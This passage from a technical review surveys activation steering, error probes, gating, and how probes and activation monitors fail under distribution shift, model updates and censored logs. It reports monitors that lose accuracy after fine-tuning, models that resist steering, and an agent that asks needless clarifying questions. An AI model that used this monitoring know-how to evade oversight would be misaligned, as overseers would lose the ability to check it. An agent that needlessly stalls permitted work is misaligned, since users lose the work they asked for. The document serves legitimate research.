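Erasure makes the opposite change, replacing the activations h with h − (h·v)v to remove their component along v. Erasing the overthinking direction corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 right answers wrong. Liu concludes that the direction is either entangled with the computation that produces right answers or a necessary part of it.

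As a control, Liu erased ten random directions on 300 questions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average and never fell by more than 2.0, while erasing the overthinking direction on the same questions lowered it by 3.9 points. This control is weaker than it looks because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions contains on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so erasing it removes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would erase an unrelated direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the overthinking direction.

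The learned non-linear change somewhat supports the idea of entanglement. Liu trained a small network to move the activations of overthinking answers towards the average for right answers, while changing the activations of right answers as little as possible. Unlike a fixed vector, the network can change each answer's activations differently. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong, a net gain with a p-value of 0.025. But the gain is no larger than the differences between unsteered runs, so the result needs repeating. A majority vote among ten answers gained 7.4 points, but took ten times as much compute as one answer.

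### The same signal as a gate and as a filter

Liu also tried steering only where a probe predicted an error. At every token, a probe at layer 16 estimated the chance that the answer would be right, and the software steered if the estimate was below a threshold. The results for 300 questions were:

| When the software steers | Change in accuracy | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
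| Always | −8.0 points | 39 | 63 |
| Estimate below 0.5 | −3.0 points | 37 | 46 |
| Estimate below 0.3 | +1.3 points | 35 | 31 |
| Strength depends on the estimate | +2.7 points | 45 | 37 |

Gating seems to have avoided some of the damage, but none of the gated versions differed reliably from no steering. The probe flagged 93% of tokens with the threshold at 0.5, and the software still steered at 61% with the stricter threshold. The experiment therefore tested something close to constant steering rather than a working gate. Liu had trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, and its estimates were badly calibrated on tokens in the middle of an answer.

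A similar probe at layer 21 was more useful for withholding answers. Its AUROC was 0.716 on answers sampled like its training data. On the test questions it was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure of output confidence. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the best scores, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.3%. It withheld an estimated 211 wrong answers and 298 right ones. Withholding them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The benefit is modest, but the operator gets it without changing the model's computation.

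*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports the same contrast for a model that runs its layers several times per token. A probe raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the system answered only 70% of questions. But steering along probe directions, giving hard questions more passes through the layers, and training a small adapter all failed to improve the model's answers.

### Output format and invented places

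*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares a behaviour that steering controls easily with one that it controls only partly, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

Output format was the easy case to steer. When asked for JSON, a common data format, this model always wraps the result in the three backticks that mark a code block. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output vector for the backticks from the one for an opening brace and added the result to the activations at layers 20 to 25. At strength 3.5, the backticks disappeared from every reply to simple arithmetic questions, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. Reading the activations along the same direction, without changing them, also distinguishes the two formats.

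The harder case was questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Gemma made up answers to about 70% of them. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. This isn't surprising, because invented names often look invented. However, a single component of the model also separated obscure real things from familiar ones almost perfectly. Steering along the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

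Galeone and colleagues then built two directions from output vectors. The detecting direction favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "Paris". The controlling direction favours refusal words such as "cannot" over compliance words such as "Yes". The cosine between these two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine between the difference of means and the controlling direction was −0.06, little more in magnitude than the 0.02 expected for random directions.

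The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models and hardly differed between Gemma versions with and without instruction training. Galeone and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a general property of language models, but the consistency may instead come from their word lists. In both directions, "I" counts positively and "The" negatively, while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the output vectors of different words were equally long and unrelated, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

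### Turning the vector by 15 degrees

To combine detection and control, Galeone and colleagues steered along

cos θ · d + sin θ · r

where d is the detecting direction and r is the part of the controlling direction at right angles to it. They chose an angle θ of 15 degrees, which gives d a weight of 0.97 and r a weight of 0.26, and tested it on 115 new questions.

| Questions | Without steering | With steering |
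|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 with plausible inventions, such as a treaty | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 55 about real things | 51 right answers | 50 right answers |

The model refused 24 more of the invented questions and lost only one right answer, the best result of the three studies. But the rotation may have contributed little, because the study did not test an unrotated vector on the 115 questions. In a pilot with 20 invented things, the model refused 60% without steering and 80% to 90% with steering at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. In another test, the detecting direction by itself cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. "Failed control" is therefore too strong a description of this case.

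Refusing also differs from answering correctly. It is the right response here because the questions have no answer. If a probe detects such questions perfectly, an operator could withhold the reply without changing the activations.

### What the angle does not predict

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle between the detecting and controlling directions predicts whether steering will work, and found that it does not. For output format, the difference of means was also nearly at right angles to the vector that controls the format. The angle in the format case is zero only if the same vector is used as both detector and control.

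There is also no single detecting direction from which to measure the angle. The difference of means and the direction from output vectors both separate invented things from real ones almost perfectly, but the cosine between them is only 0.11. The angle does not determine the model's behaviour either, since Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented things even though its two directions were nearly at right angles.

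Their replacement is a practical test of whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The direction for format detects it with an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction detects invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The test fits the two behaviours they studied, but it has not yet predicted the result for a new one. It also can't be run until someone has found a direction that controls the behaviour.

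Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that control over refusal isn't limited to one direction either. Kazei obtained three refusal vectors in Qwen3-1.7B, using a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature and direct optimisation of the effect. The vectors were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each made the model begin most of its made-up answers with the opening words of a refusal.

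### Competing explanations

Entanglement would explain why strong pushes do harm. If the direction that correlates with errors also carries information the model needs, a push along it changes that information too. Liu compared the overthinking direction with the refusal direction, which hardly overlaps with the directions for failure, and suggests measuring such overlap before steering. This is still a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only one behaviour that responded to steering and one that didn't.

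A simpler explanation for steering that has no particular effect is that many directions may correlate with correctness. Training a probe selects one that predicts well, but the later layers may not use it. If they don't, steering along it should do about as much as a random push of the same size. This matches the results at the weak settings in the triage study, where steering along the fitted vector corrected five hazards and lost five, while a random vector corrected seven and lost seven.

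In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a game where it had to collect a key and reach a goal on a small grid. From the activations near the end of the agent's reasoning, a predictor could estimate fairly well how settled the agent was on its next move. Adding a direction associated with a different move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations over 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

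Changing the text worked much better than steering the activations. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The agent's preference switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. The comparison slightly favours text, because the sentence named the desired move, while the predictor detected how settled the agent was but not which move it preferred.

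The gap in their title is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the agent made, based on the probes' estimate of the agent's position. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning. The values came from a model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, so the size of the first gap means little. Three examples in which the agent reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it are clearer evidence that information doesn't always guide action.

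Models can also counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability with the steering still on. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the rate to 2.8%, and telling the model to stop if it went off topic raised it to 14.8%.

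This open resistance can explain very little of the failure to correct medical answers. It occurred in fewer than 1% of responses from the smaller models, including the Llama model that Liu used. It also seems to occur mainly when the model has written something plainly off topic, which steering towards a different diagnosis doesn't necessarily cause. A model might compensate for steering without saying so, but McKenzie and colleagues did not measure that.

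Sometimes the model lacks the answer. A vector can change how the model uses what it has learned, but a fixed direction for correctness can't supply a different missing fact for each question. Kazei found no distinct feature for made-up answers in Qwen3-1.7B, and suggests that the model answers in its ordinary way without having the fact. Missing knowledge can't fully explain why steering fails, though, because steering also didn't help in the cases Liu chose, which the model usually got right.

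### Where steering works

With format and refusal, the model can already produce either outcome, and its first few tokens largely determine which one it produces. Medical reasoning is different because a correct diagnosis depends on many steps, and the same vector would have to improve each of them for every patient.

Even refusals are hard to produce reliably by steering. When Liu steered Llama towards refusal to check that the code worked, refusals on 50 borderline requests rose from four to nine at the best setting, and steering in the opposite direction had no clear effect. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B on questions where it would otherwise have made up an answer. Every reply then began like a refusal, but only about a third ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to write the same opening words, without changing its activations, produced refusals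 at the same rate.

When steered toward refusal, Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals if the steering vector was larger than the activation vector, and 30 to 40% if it was smaller. When Qwen was steered toward refusal, about two-thirds of its replies didn't end as refusals, although a test that checked only first tokens would have counted every reply as a success. Steering Qwen away from refusal turned most refusals into made-up answers but left originally correct answers intact, so the vector controlled whether the model attempted an answer but not whether it knew one.

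## Steering only when a probe predicts an error

A steering vector that corrects some wrong answers usually makes some right ones wrong. A natural way to limit this is gating, which means steering only when a probe predicts an error. The probe determines when to steer, and a second vector, which may come from a different source, determines what changes.

### What a gate can add

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and a gate flags 80% of the questions the model would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right. The gate flags 440 questions in total. The table shows the net change in right answers for three hypothetical steering vectors, assuming each works equally well on flagged and unflagged questions.

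| Effect of the vector | Always steer | Steer when the gate fires | Steer a random 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 30% of wrong answers, spoils 20% of right ones | 0 | +72 | 0 |
| Corrects none, spoils 20% | −120 | −24 | −53 |
| Corrects 30%, spoils none | +120 | +96 | +53 |

The first row shows the case gating is meant for. In the second, gating does much better than constant steering, but the model would do even better with no steering. In the third, the vector does no harm, so gating only reduces the number of corrections.

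A gated system should therefore outperform both the plain model and random firing at the same rate. The random control is necessary because any gate reduces the amount of steering, and using a harmful vector less does less harm regardless of where the steering is removed. Only the gap between the last two columns is due to the probe. Vasudev and colleagues used the same control when they interrupted agents at random moments. Liu's gate fired too often to test the idea.

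### Fifty neurons and a failure predictor

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRAS, a gated method. (These are not the Dong and colleagues who studied early exit.) AdaRAS changes individual neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer's main sub-network, rather than the whole residual stream.

To choose neurons for AIME, AdaRAS compares each neuron's average activation in right and wrong solutions to the same 15 problems. It keeps only neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other, then takes the 50 with the largest difference. When AdaRAS steers, it pushes these neurons at every token towards their values in right solutions.

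The gate is a small neural network that uses the model's activations on the prompt to predict whether the model will fail. Its AUROC on AIME was 0.83. AdaRAS steers the whole answer if the gate predicts a failure, and otherwise does not steer. The table gives the number of problems Qwen3-1.7B solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
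|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 11 | 9 |
| Steering random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 | 10 |
| AdaRAS with the gate | 14 | 12 |

The gains of "over 13%" in the paper's abstract are three problems in each year.

Dong and colleagues write that steering without the gate made some right answers wrong. They don't say how many, but the table implies a minimum. All these runs used the most probable token at each step, so the gated answer to each problem is either the plain model's answer or the steered one. Gated steering solved three more problems than constant steering, so constant steering must have made at least three of the plain model's 20 right answers wrong. Constant steering still solved three more problems than the plain model, so it must have corrected at least six wrong answers.

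The same reasoning lets us estimate the result of a random control, which the paper lacks. Steering a random share of the problems would solve between 20 and 23 of them on average, whatever the share. AdaRAS with its gate solved 26, so the gate's choices seem to have helped, but the evidence is weak. In the case most favorable to the gate, the gated and ungated versions differed on only three problems and its choices were correct on all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The paper also describes searching for the best steering strength but doesn't mention using separate questions for the search, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

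AdaRAS also beat the plain model on the other eight benchmarks, but by smaller margins. It solved eight more problems out of 150 on an extended AIME set, eight more out of 500 on MATH-500 and ten more out of 1,319 on GSM8K.

In a test that separates the gate's effect from the vector's, Dong and colleagues added the same kind of gate to a weaker vector, which used a probe's weights to choose the neurons. With a gate of this quality, the vector did little better than when it was applied constantly. The gate gained nine problems on GSM8K, and across the other nine benchmarks it gained nine and lost nine.

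### Sparing the checks that correct errors

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) ran the random control directly, in a system that steers for a different purpose. Reasoning models often stop to recheck their work, in paragraphs that begin with words such as "Wait". To save tokens, VERS adds a vector at paragraph breaks that makes these checks less likely. With Qwen3-1.7B, it saved 45.8% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, it saved only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because more of the checks are necessary there.

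The ideal gate would switch the steering off just before a useful check. To find these checks, Vitenko made the model give a provisional answer before and after each of 43,539 checks in unsteered runs. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged and 56% left a wrong answer wrong. A probe at each paragraph break predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether a useful check would start next, which is about the same as the AUROC of the failure predictor in AdaRAS.

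The gate fires at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores. Each time it fires, the software skips steering at that break and the next three. In unsteered runs, a gate at this threshold caught 37% of the useful checks, compared with 10% for random firing. But useful checks follow only about one break in 200, so only about one firing in 50 comes just before a useful check.

The control also skipped blocks of four breaks, but Vitenko started the blocks at random and adjusted how often they occurred until both versions left about the same share of breaks unsteered. The test used 400 hard MATH problems with four answers to each. The last two rows come from a sample of 200 answers per version.

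| | Random skipping | Skipping chosen by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks left unsteered | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy | 87.75% | 86.75% |
| Tokens saved | 29.5% | 20.1% |
| Useful checks per answer | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Redundant checks per answer | 2.9 | 7.6 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to +0.6 points), but the loss of token savings is clear. The probe often fired at the start of a long run of mostly redundant checks, and the pause in steering let the model complete the whole run. The model made only 0.115 useful checks per answer with steering at every break, and four times as many with the gate. Without the random control, the gate could have looked successful.

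The redundant checks explain the extra tokens, but not why accuracy failed to rise when the gate preserved twice as many useful checks. The way checks were labeled may be the reason. A check counts as useful if the answer went from wrong to right during it, but the model might have corrected the error later anyway. The probe learned to predict when corrections happen, not which checks are necessary. Identifying the necessary ones would require suppressing individual checks and seeing which answers end up wrong.

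Vitenko also tried to make the vector itself selective by building it only from redundant checks. This vector was almost identical to one built from useful checks (cosine similarity of at least 0.98), and steering with it reduced accuracy about as much as steering with the original.

### An agent that asks needless questions

Gating worked far better in a small simulated office. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave an agent a workspace with three items and one-line requests, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The agent had to act on one item or ask a question. Half of the requests matched exactly one item, and the other half were ambiguous. Qwen2.5-3B asked an unnecessary question for 84% of the unambiguous requests.

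The gate combines two probes. One estimates whether the request is ambiguous, and the other estimates whether the model is about to ask a clarifying question. The gate fires when the request seems clear but the model is about to ask anyway. The software then moves the activations once, at the last token of the prompt, along the second probe's direction to a value associated with acting.

Zavattari and colleagues repeated the test three times, each time with newly fitted probes and 200 new scenarios. An automatic overseer watched some of the scenarios and stepped in when the agent made a mistake. Despite the title, this overseer is a fixed rule with access to the right response, though two human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts. The table gives counts with and without gated steering.

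| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's interventions | 67 → 9 | 65 → 0 | 72 → 2 |
| All failures, watched or not | 91 → 24 | 86 → 17 | 95 → 16 |
| Actions on ambiguous requests | 8 → 11 | 6 → 8 | 5 → 9 |

Telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the overseer step in more often in all three tests.

The researchers set their criteria for success before the runs, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. They recorded the criteria only in their own notes, so readers can't verify this. They also report having to replace one planned confidence interval because it isn't defined for a ratio such as the overseer's workload.

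The last row of the table shows the wrong actions the gate added. If all the other failures were needless questions, the gate removed about 25 of them for every wrong action it added. That is a good trade-off if a wrong action means opening the wrong file, but possibly a bad one if it means sending a confidential draft to the wrong person. The overseer's rule counts both mistakes equally.

The main results include no control that steers at random, but the question counts allow a rough estimate of its effect. Without steering, the agent asked about 80 to 90 needless questions per test and about 93 justified ones. If the vector turns both kinds into actions equally often, steering at random would remove slightly more justified questions than needless ones. On that assumption, nearly all of the benefit comes from using the gate to select when to steer.

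A replication on Gemma 2 2B supports this, though not as the researchers had planned. As a control, they built a second direction from the difference in activations between a prompt telling the agent always to ask and one telling it never to ask. Under the same gate, this control had no effect on Qwen, but on Gemma it reduced the overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the intended direction. The two directions overlap considerably in Gemma (cosine about 0.5) and hardly at all in Qwen. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the gate, and that the best vector has to be found separately for each model.

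This task is easier than correcting mathematics for several reasons. The error is very common, whereas the checks that Vitenko's probe targeted were rare. Qwen can already do the right thing, since it acted on the correct item 95% of the time when the researchers pushed it to act. The outcome also depends on a single choice at the start of the reply. Finally, the two probes together identify both the mistake and its remedy, while an ordinary correctness probe indicates only that something is wrong.

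The ambiguity probe did not provide useful steering vectors. Moving Qwen's activations along its direction towards "unambiguous" stopped at most one of 74 needless questions. But the same probe is half of a gate that works. The invented triage example had a similar split, with one number used to decide when to steer and the other used to change the reply.

### Predicting whether steering will succeed

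An error probe flags errors that steering cannot correct as readily as errors that steering can correct. A better trigger would predict the outcome of applying the steering vector.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, built such a predictor for style, format and content. They steered three small models towards 150 properties, such as using emojis or writing as a caring friend, at many strengths, and collected 1.4 million replies. A language model sorted the replies into three groups: those where steering was too weak to produce the property, those where it succeeded, and those where it was so strong that the reply no longer made sense. Across all strengths, steering succeeded in only 11 to 23% of cases, depending on the model and the type of vector.

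The predictor needs only the start of a reply. The model writes six tokens with steering on, and the software then passes the same tokens through the model with steering off. Because the text is identical, any difference in the activations comes from the steering vector. A set of decision trees uses these differences, such as how far the activations moved in the intended direction, to predict which of the three outcomes the full reply will have.

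Fan and colleagues measured the predictor's accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. An outcome's F1 score is high only if the predictor finds most cases of that outcome and raises few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. For difference-of-means vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.8 on properties from the training data and 0.72 on new ones. For vectors made from probe weights, it was 0.68 to 0.74 on properties from the training data and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

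The predictor was best at detecting excessive steering, catching 87 to 93% of these cases. A gate could then discard the six tokens and start again without the vector before the user sees the damaged output. The predictor was worst at detecting success, and misclassified 20 to 37% of successful cases as steering that was too weak. A gate based on it would therefore lose a good part of the benefit of steering.

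Fan and colleagues used the predictor to search for a suitable strength for each prompt. Their system tries up to 20 strengths, most promising first, and stops when the judging model accepts a reply. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every one, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The search depends on a judge that can recognise success, which is easy for emojis. A system trying to correct a medical answer has no such judge, because if it had one it wouldn't need the steering.

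These results also don't show that the same method can predict whether steering will correct an answer. Six tokens may well be enough to predict that a reply will contain emojis, but a diagnosis can go wrong hundreds of tokens later. Predicting corrections would also require different labels. Fan and colleagues left out prompts for which the unsteered model already produced the property, so the successes in their analysis are mostly due to steering. For correctness, the model would have to answer each training question several times with the vector and several times without it, so that the predictor could learn the difference between the two success rates.

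Fan and colleagues adapt their three outcomes from Hedström and colleagues, who proposed a stricter rule in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (2025). Their method steers only where it can certify a benefit. With vectors like Liu's, which produced no reliable gain, it should almost never steer.

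## When the inputs, the model or the intervention changes what the signal means

A gate, like any other trigger, depends on a probe fitted to a particular model's answers to particular questions, when nobody was acting on the predictions. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones on which an operator later uses the probe. New inputs, an update to the model or the intervention itself can cause it. The probe still produces a score for every case, so the operator may not be able to tell from the scores alone that their meaning has changed.

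### A detector that recognised the task

If the wrong answers in a probe's training data are also longer, come from a different source or concern a harder topic, the probe can separate them from the right ones by length, source or topic. Fitting selects weights that separate the two groups, whether or not those weights track correctness. The triage probe, for example, may have partly detected which messages physicians had written.

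Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked hallucinations (here, statements that the supplied material does not support). The answers come from three tasks, one of which is to describe a business using structured data in the prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the published rates imply these counts if each task has 150 test answers:

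| Task | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a business | 123 | 27 |
| Answer a question | 52 | 98 |
| Summarise a news story | 51 | 99 |

Flagging every business description and nothing else catches 54% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 12% of the sound answers, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal computation, scored 0.73 to 0.75 overall but only 0.40 within the business descriptions, which is worse than guessing. A linear probe on the activations achieved an AUROC of 1.0 at detecting structured data in prompts, so any detector that uses activations can learn this shortcut.

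Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors fitted or tuned on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. SAPLMA in the table is the classifier Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
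| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

The business descriptions explain only part of this collapse. RAGTruth's question-answering task resembles SQuAD, but a logistic regression fitted only on that task also scored just 0.509 on SQuAD.

Two details make the result less clear-cut. The logistic regression's AUROC on RAGTruth equals its published precision or recall to four decimal places on every task, which suggests that the researchers computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. If so, a threshold that no longer suited the new data would look like a lost signal. But SAPLMA fell almost as far, and its figures don't show this pattern. Also, people labeled the RAGTruth answers, while a language model labeled the SQuAD ones.

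Other probes have lost much less, including those that Silva and colleagues fitted to coding agents. But 18 of 44 early-exit transfers also exceeded the risk limit when the task changed, and Liu's gate misfired on tokens in the middle of an answer. Nobody can reliably predict whether a probe will still work after one of these changes.

A similar confusion affects probes meant to warn of harmful behaviour. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) tested whether such probes can predict an action before the model takes it. One direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000, but it never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response the researchers had started.

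Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best predictor of what the model would do next reached 0.801, only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted on one subject and used on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings. In a test with Gemma, two scenarios began with the same text, and the model's activations could not be told apart until the texts diverged. This must be true of any model, since the same input produces the same activations, so a probe can't predict an action that depends on something the agent has yet to read.

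### When the model has learned the shortcut

On RAGTruth, the detectors relied on a shortcut. A language model can also rely on a shortcut, and its activations may then be much the same when it answers wrongly as when it answers correctly.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on short biographies of 10,000 invented people and controlled how strongly surnames predicted facts such as birthplace. The surname determined a fact with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose the fact at random. They then asked the models about people from the training data and about new people, created by changing middle names. They tested whether detectors, including linear probes, could separate remembered answers from made-up ones.

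Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9, and most became unreliable. Adding the invented facts to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the same decline. In another version, the wording of the question correlated with the type of fact. As that correlation grew, the AUROC of a detector based on the probability the model assigned to the text collapsed from about 1.0. A likely reason is that a strong pattern provides an answer for both strangers and known people, so the model computes both answers in much the same way.

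Wang and colleagues tested real models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. They divided the questions into five groups by this overlap. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, error detection got worse as the overlap increased, and in the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears with "computer scientist" far more often.

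This part of the study is weaker because the researchers could not control the associations in real models, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also repeated their answers more consistently when the overlap was high, so these errors are probably closer to the self-consistent kind that retrying rarely corrects.

### The same detector at a different failure rate

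New inputs may also change only how often the model fails. As the example with Di Cicco's programming tasks showed, a larger share of the alarms is false when failures are rarer, even if the probe works exactly as well as before. If p is the base failure rate, t the share of failures that the trigger flags and f the share of successes it flags, then

share of alarms that are false = (1 − p)·f / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

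The trigger in the table flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes whatever the failure rate, so its AUROC is 0.8 in every row.

| Base failure rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 480 | 80 | 14% |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 37% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 92% |

If an operator tests a trigger on hard benchmark problems and then uses it on everyday requests without changing the threshold, most of its alarms will probably be false.

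If only the failure rate has changed, the operator can estimate the new one without any labels. The share of cases that set off the trigger is a = p·t + (1 − p)·f, which gives

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

If the trigger fires on 26% of cases, the estimated failure rate is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 10%. The operator can then correct the probe's probabilities by multiplying its predicted odds of failure by the new base odds and dividing by the old base odds.

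This fails if the probe has learned a shortcut. Suppose a service only answers questions and summarises news, and its operator uses the rule that flags business descriptions. The rule never flags anything, so a is 0 and the formula gives a failure rate of −28%. The real rate, from the counts above, is 34%. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but a smaller change in the mix of tasks would produce a wrong rate that looks plausible. The only dependable check is to test the rule on a sample of new cases with known answers.

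### An update to the model

A probe's weights refer to particular directions in one model's activations. An update can move those directions while the probe stays as it was.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how updating a model affects probes fitted before the update. (This is not the Duan who studied agents' recovery from errors.) Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B for four properties of a prompt, including whether it was harmful and whether it contained private information. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and applied the old probes unchanged. Some updates were quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

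| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended on which property a probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8% of those for prompts the model should refuse. A small drop in AUROC could also accompany a larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

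A second study, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), found a similar result. The AUROC of ordinary probes on Qwen2.5 3B fell by about 0.08 to 0.10 after small updates that trained the model to refuse harmful requests, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop. AUROC fell considerably less for probes that used activations expressed relative to a set of reference examples.

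The information usually remains in the model after an update. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An even easier repair needs no labels. The operator runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 probes tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the loss, which is a lenient standard, but the average scores after repair were close to the original ones.

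The label-free repair is riskier for a correctness probe than for a probe that detects harmful prompts. Duan could keep the same labels because a harmful prompt is still harmful after the model is updated, but an update can change which questions the model answers correctly. If fine-tuning teaches a model geometry, mapping its new activations back onto the old ones could make the probe predict that the model will still fail at geometry. To check for this, the operator has to run the updated model on questions with known answers.

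One small study does test a correctness probe after an update. For *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a project report for a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning with an exact checker raised the accuracy of the model's first answers from 29% to 55%. On the trained model, a probe fitted before this training had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted afterwards. The earlier probe therefore still ranked answers almost as well, despite the large change in the model's ability. A fixed threshold might not have worked as well after training, because the model failed less often.

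### What stopped runs leave out of the record

The intervention also changes the data. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs a week, of which 600 would succeed and 400 would fail. A trigger flags 320 of the failures and 120 of the successes, and the system stops all 440.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 320 | 440 stopped |
| Not flagged | 480 | 80 | 480 succeeded, 80 failed |

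The first two columns are hypothetical for the flagged runs, because the team stopped those runs and can't know how they would have ended. Statisticians call such outcomes censored. If the team counts every stopped run as a failure, the log contains 520 failures, and the trigger seems to catch 85% of them with no false alarms. A new probe fitted to this log would mostly learn to imitate the old trigger. If the team leaves the stopped runs out, the new probe has no examples of the cases where the decision matters most.

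Now suppose an update makes the agent better at hard tasks, so that half of the 320 flagged failures would succeed if they continued. If the probe still flags the same runs, the log looks the same, but the system stops 280 runs a week that would have succeeded, up from 120.

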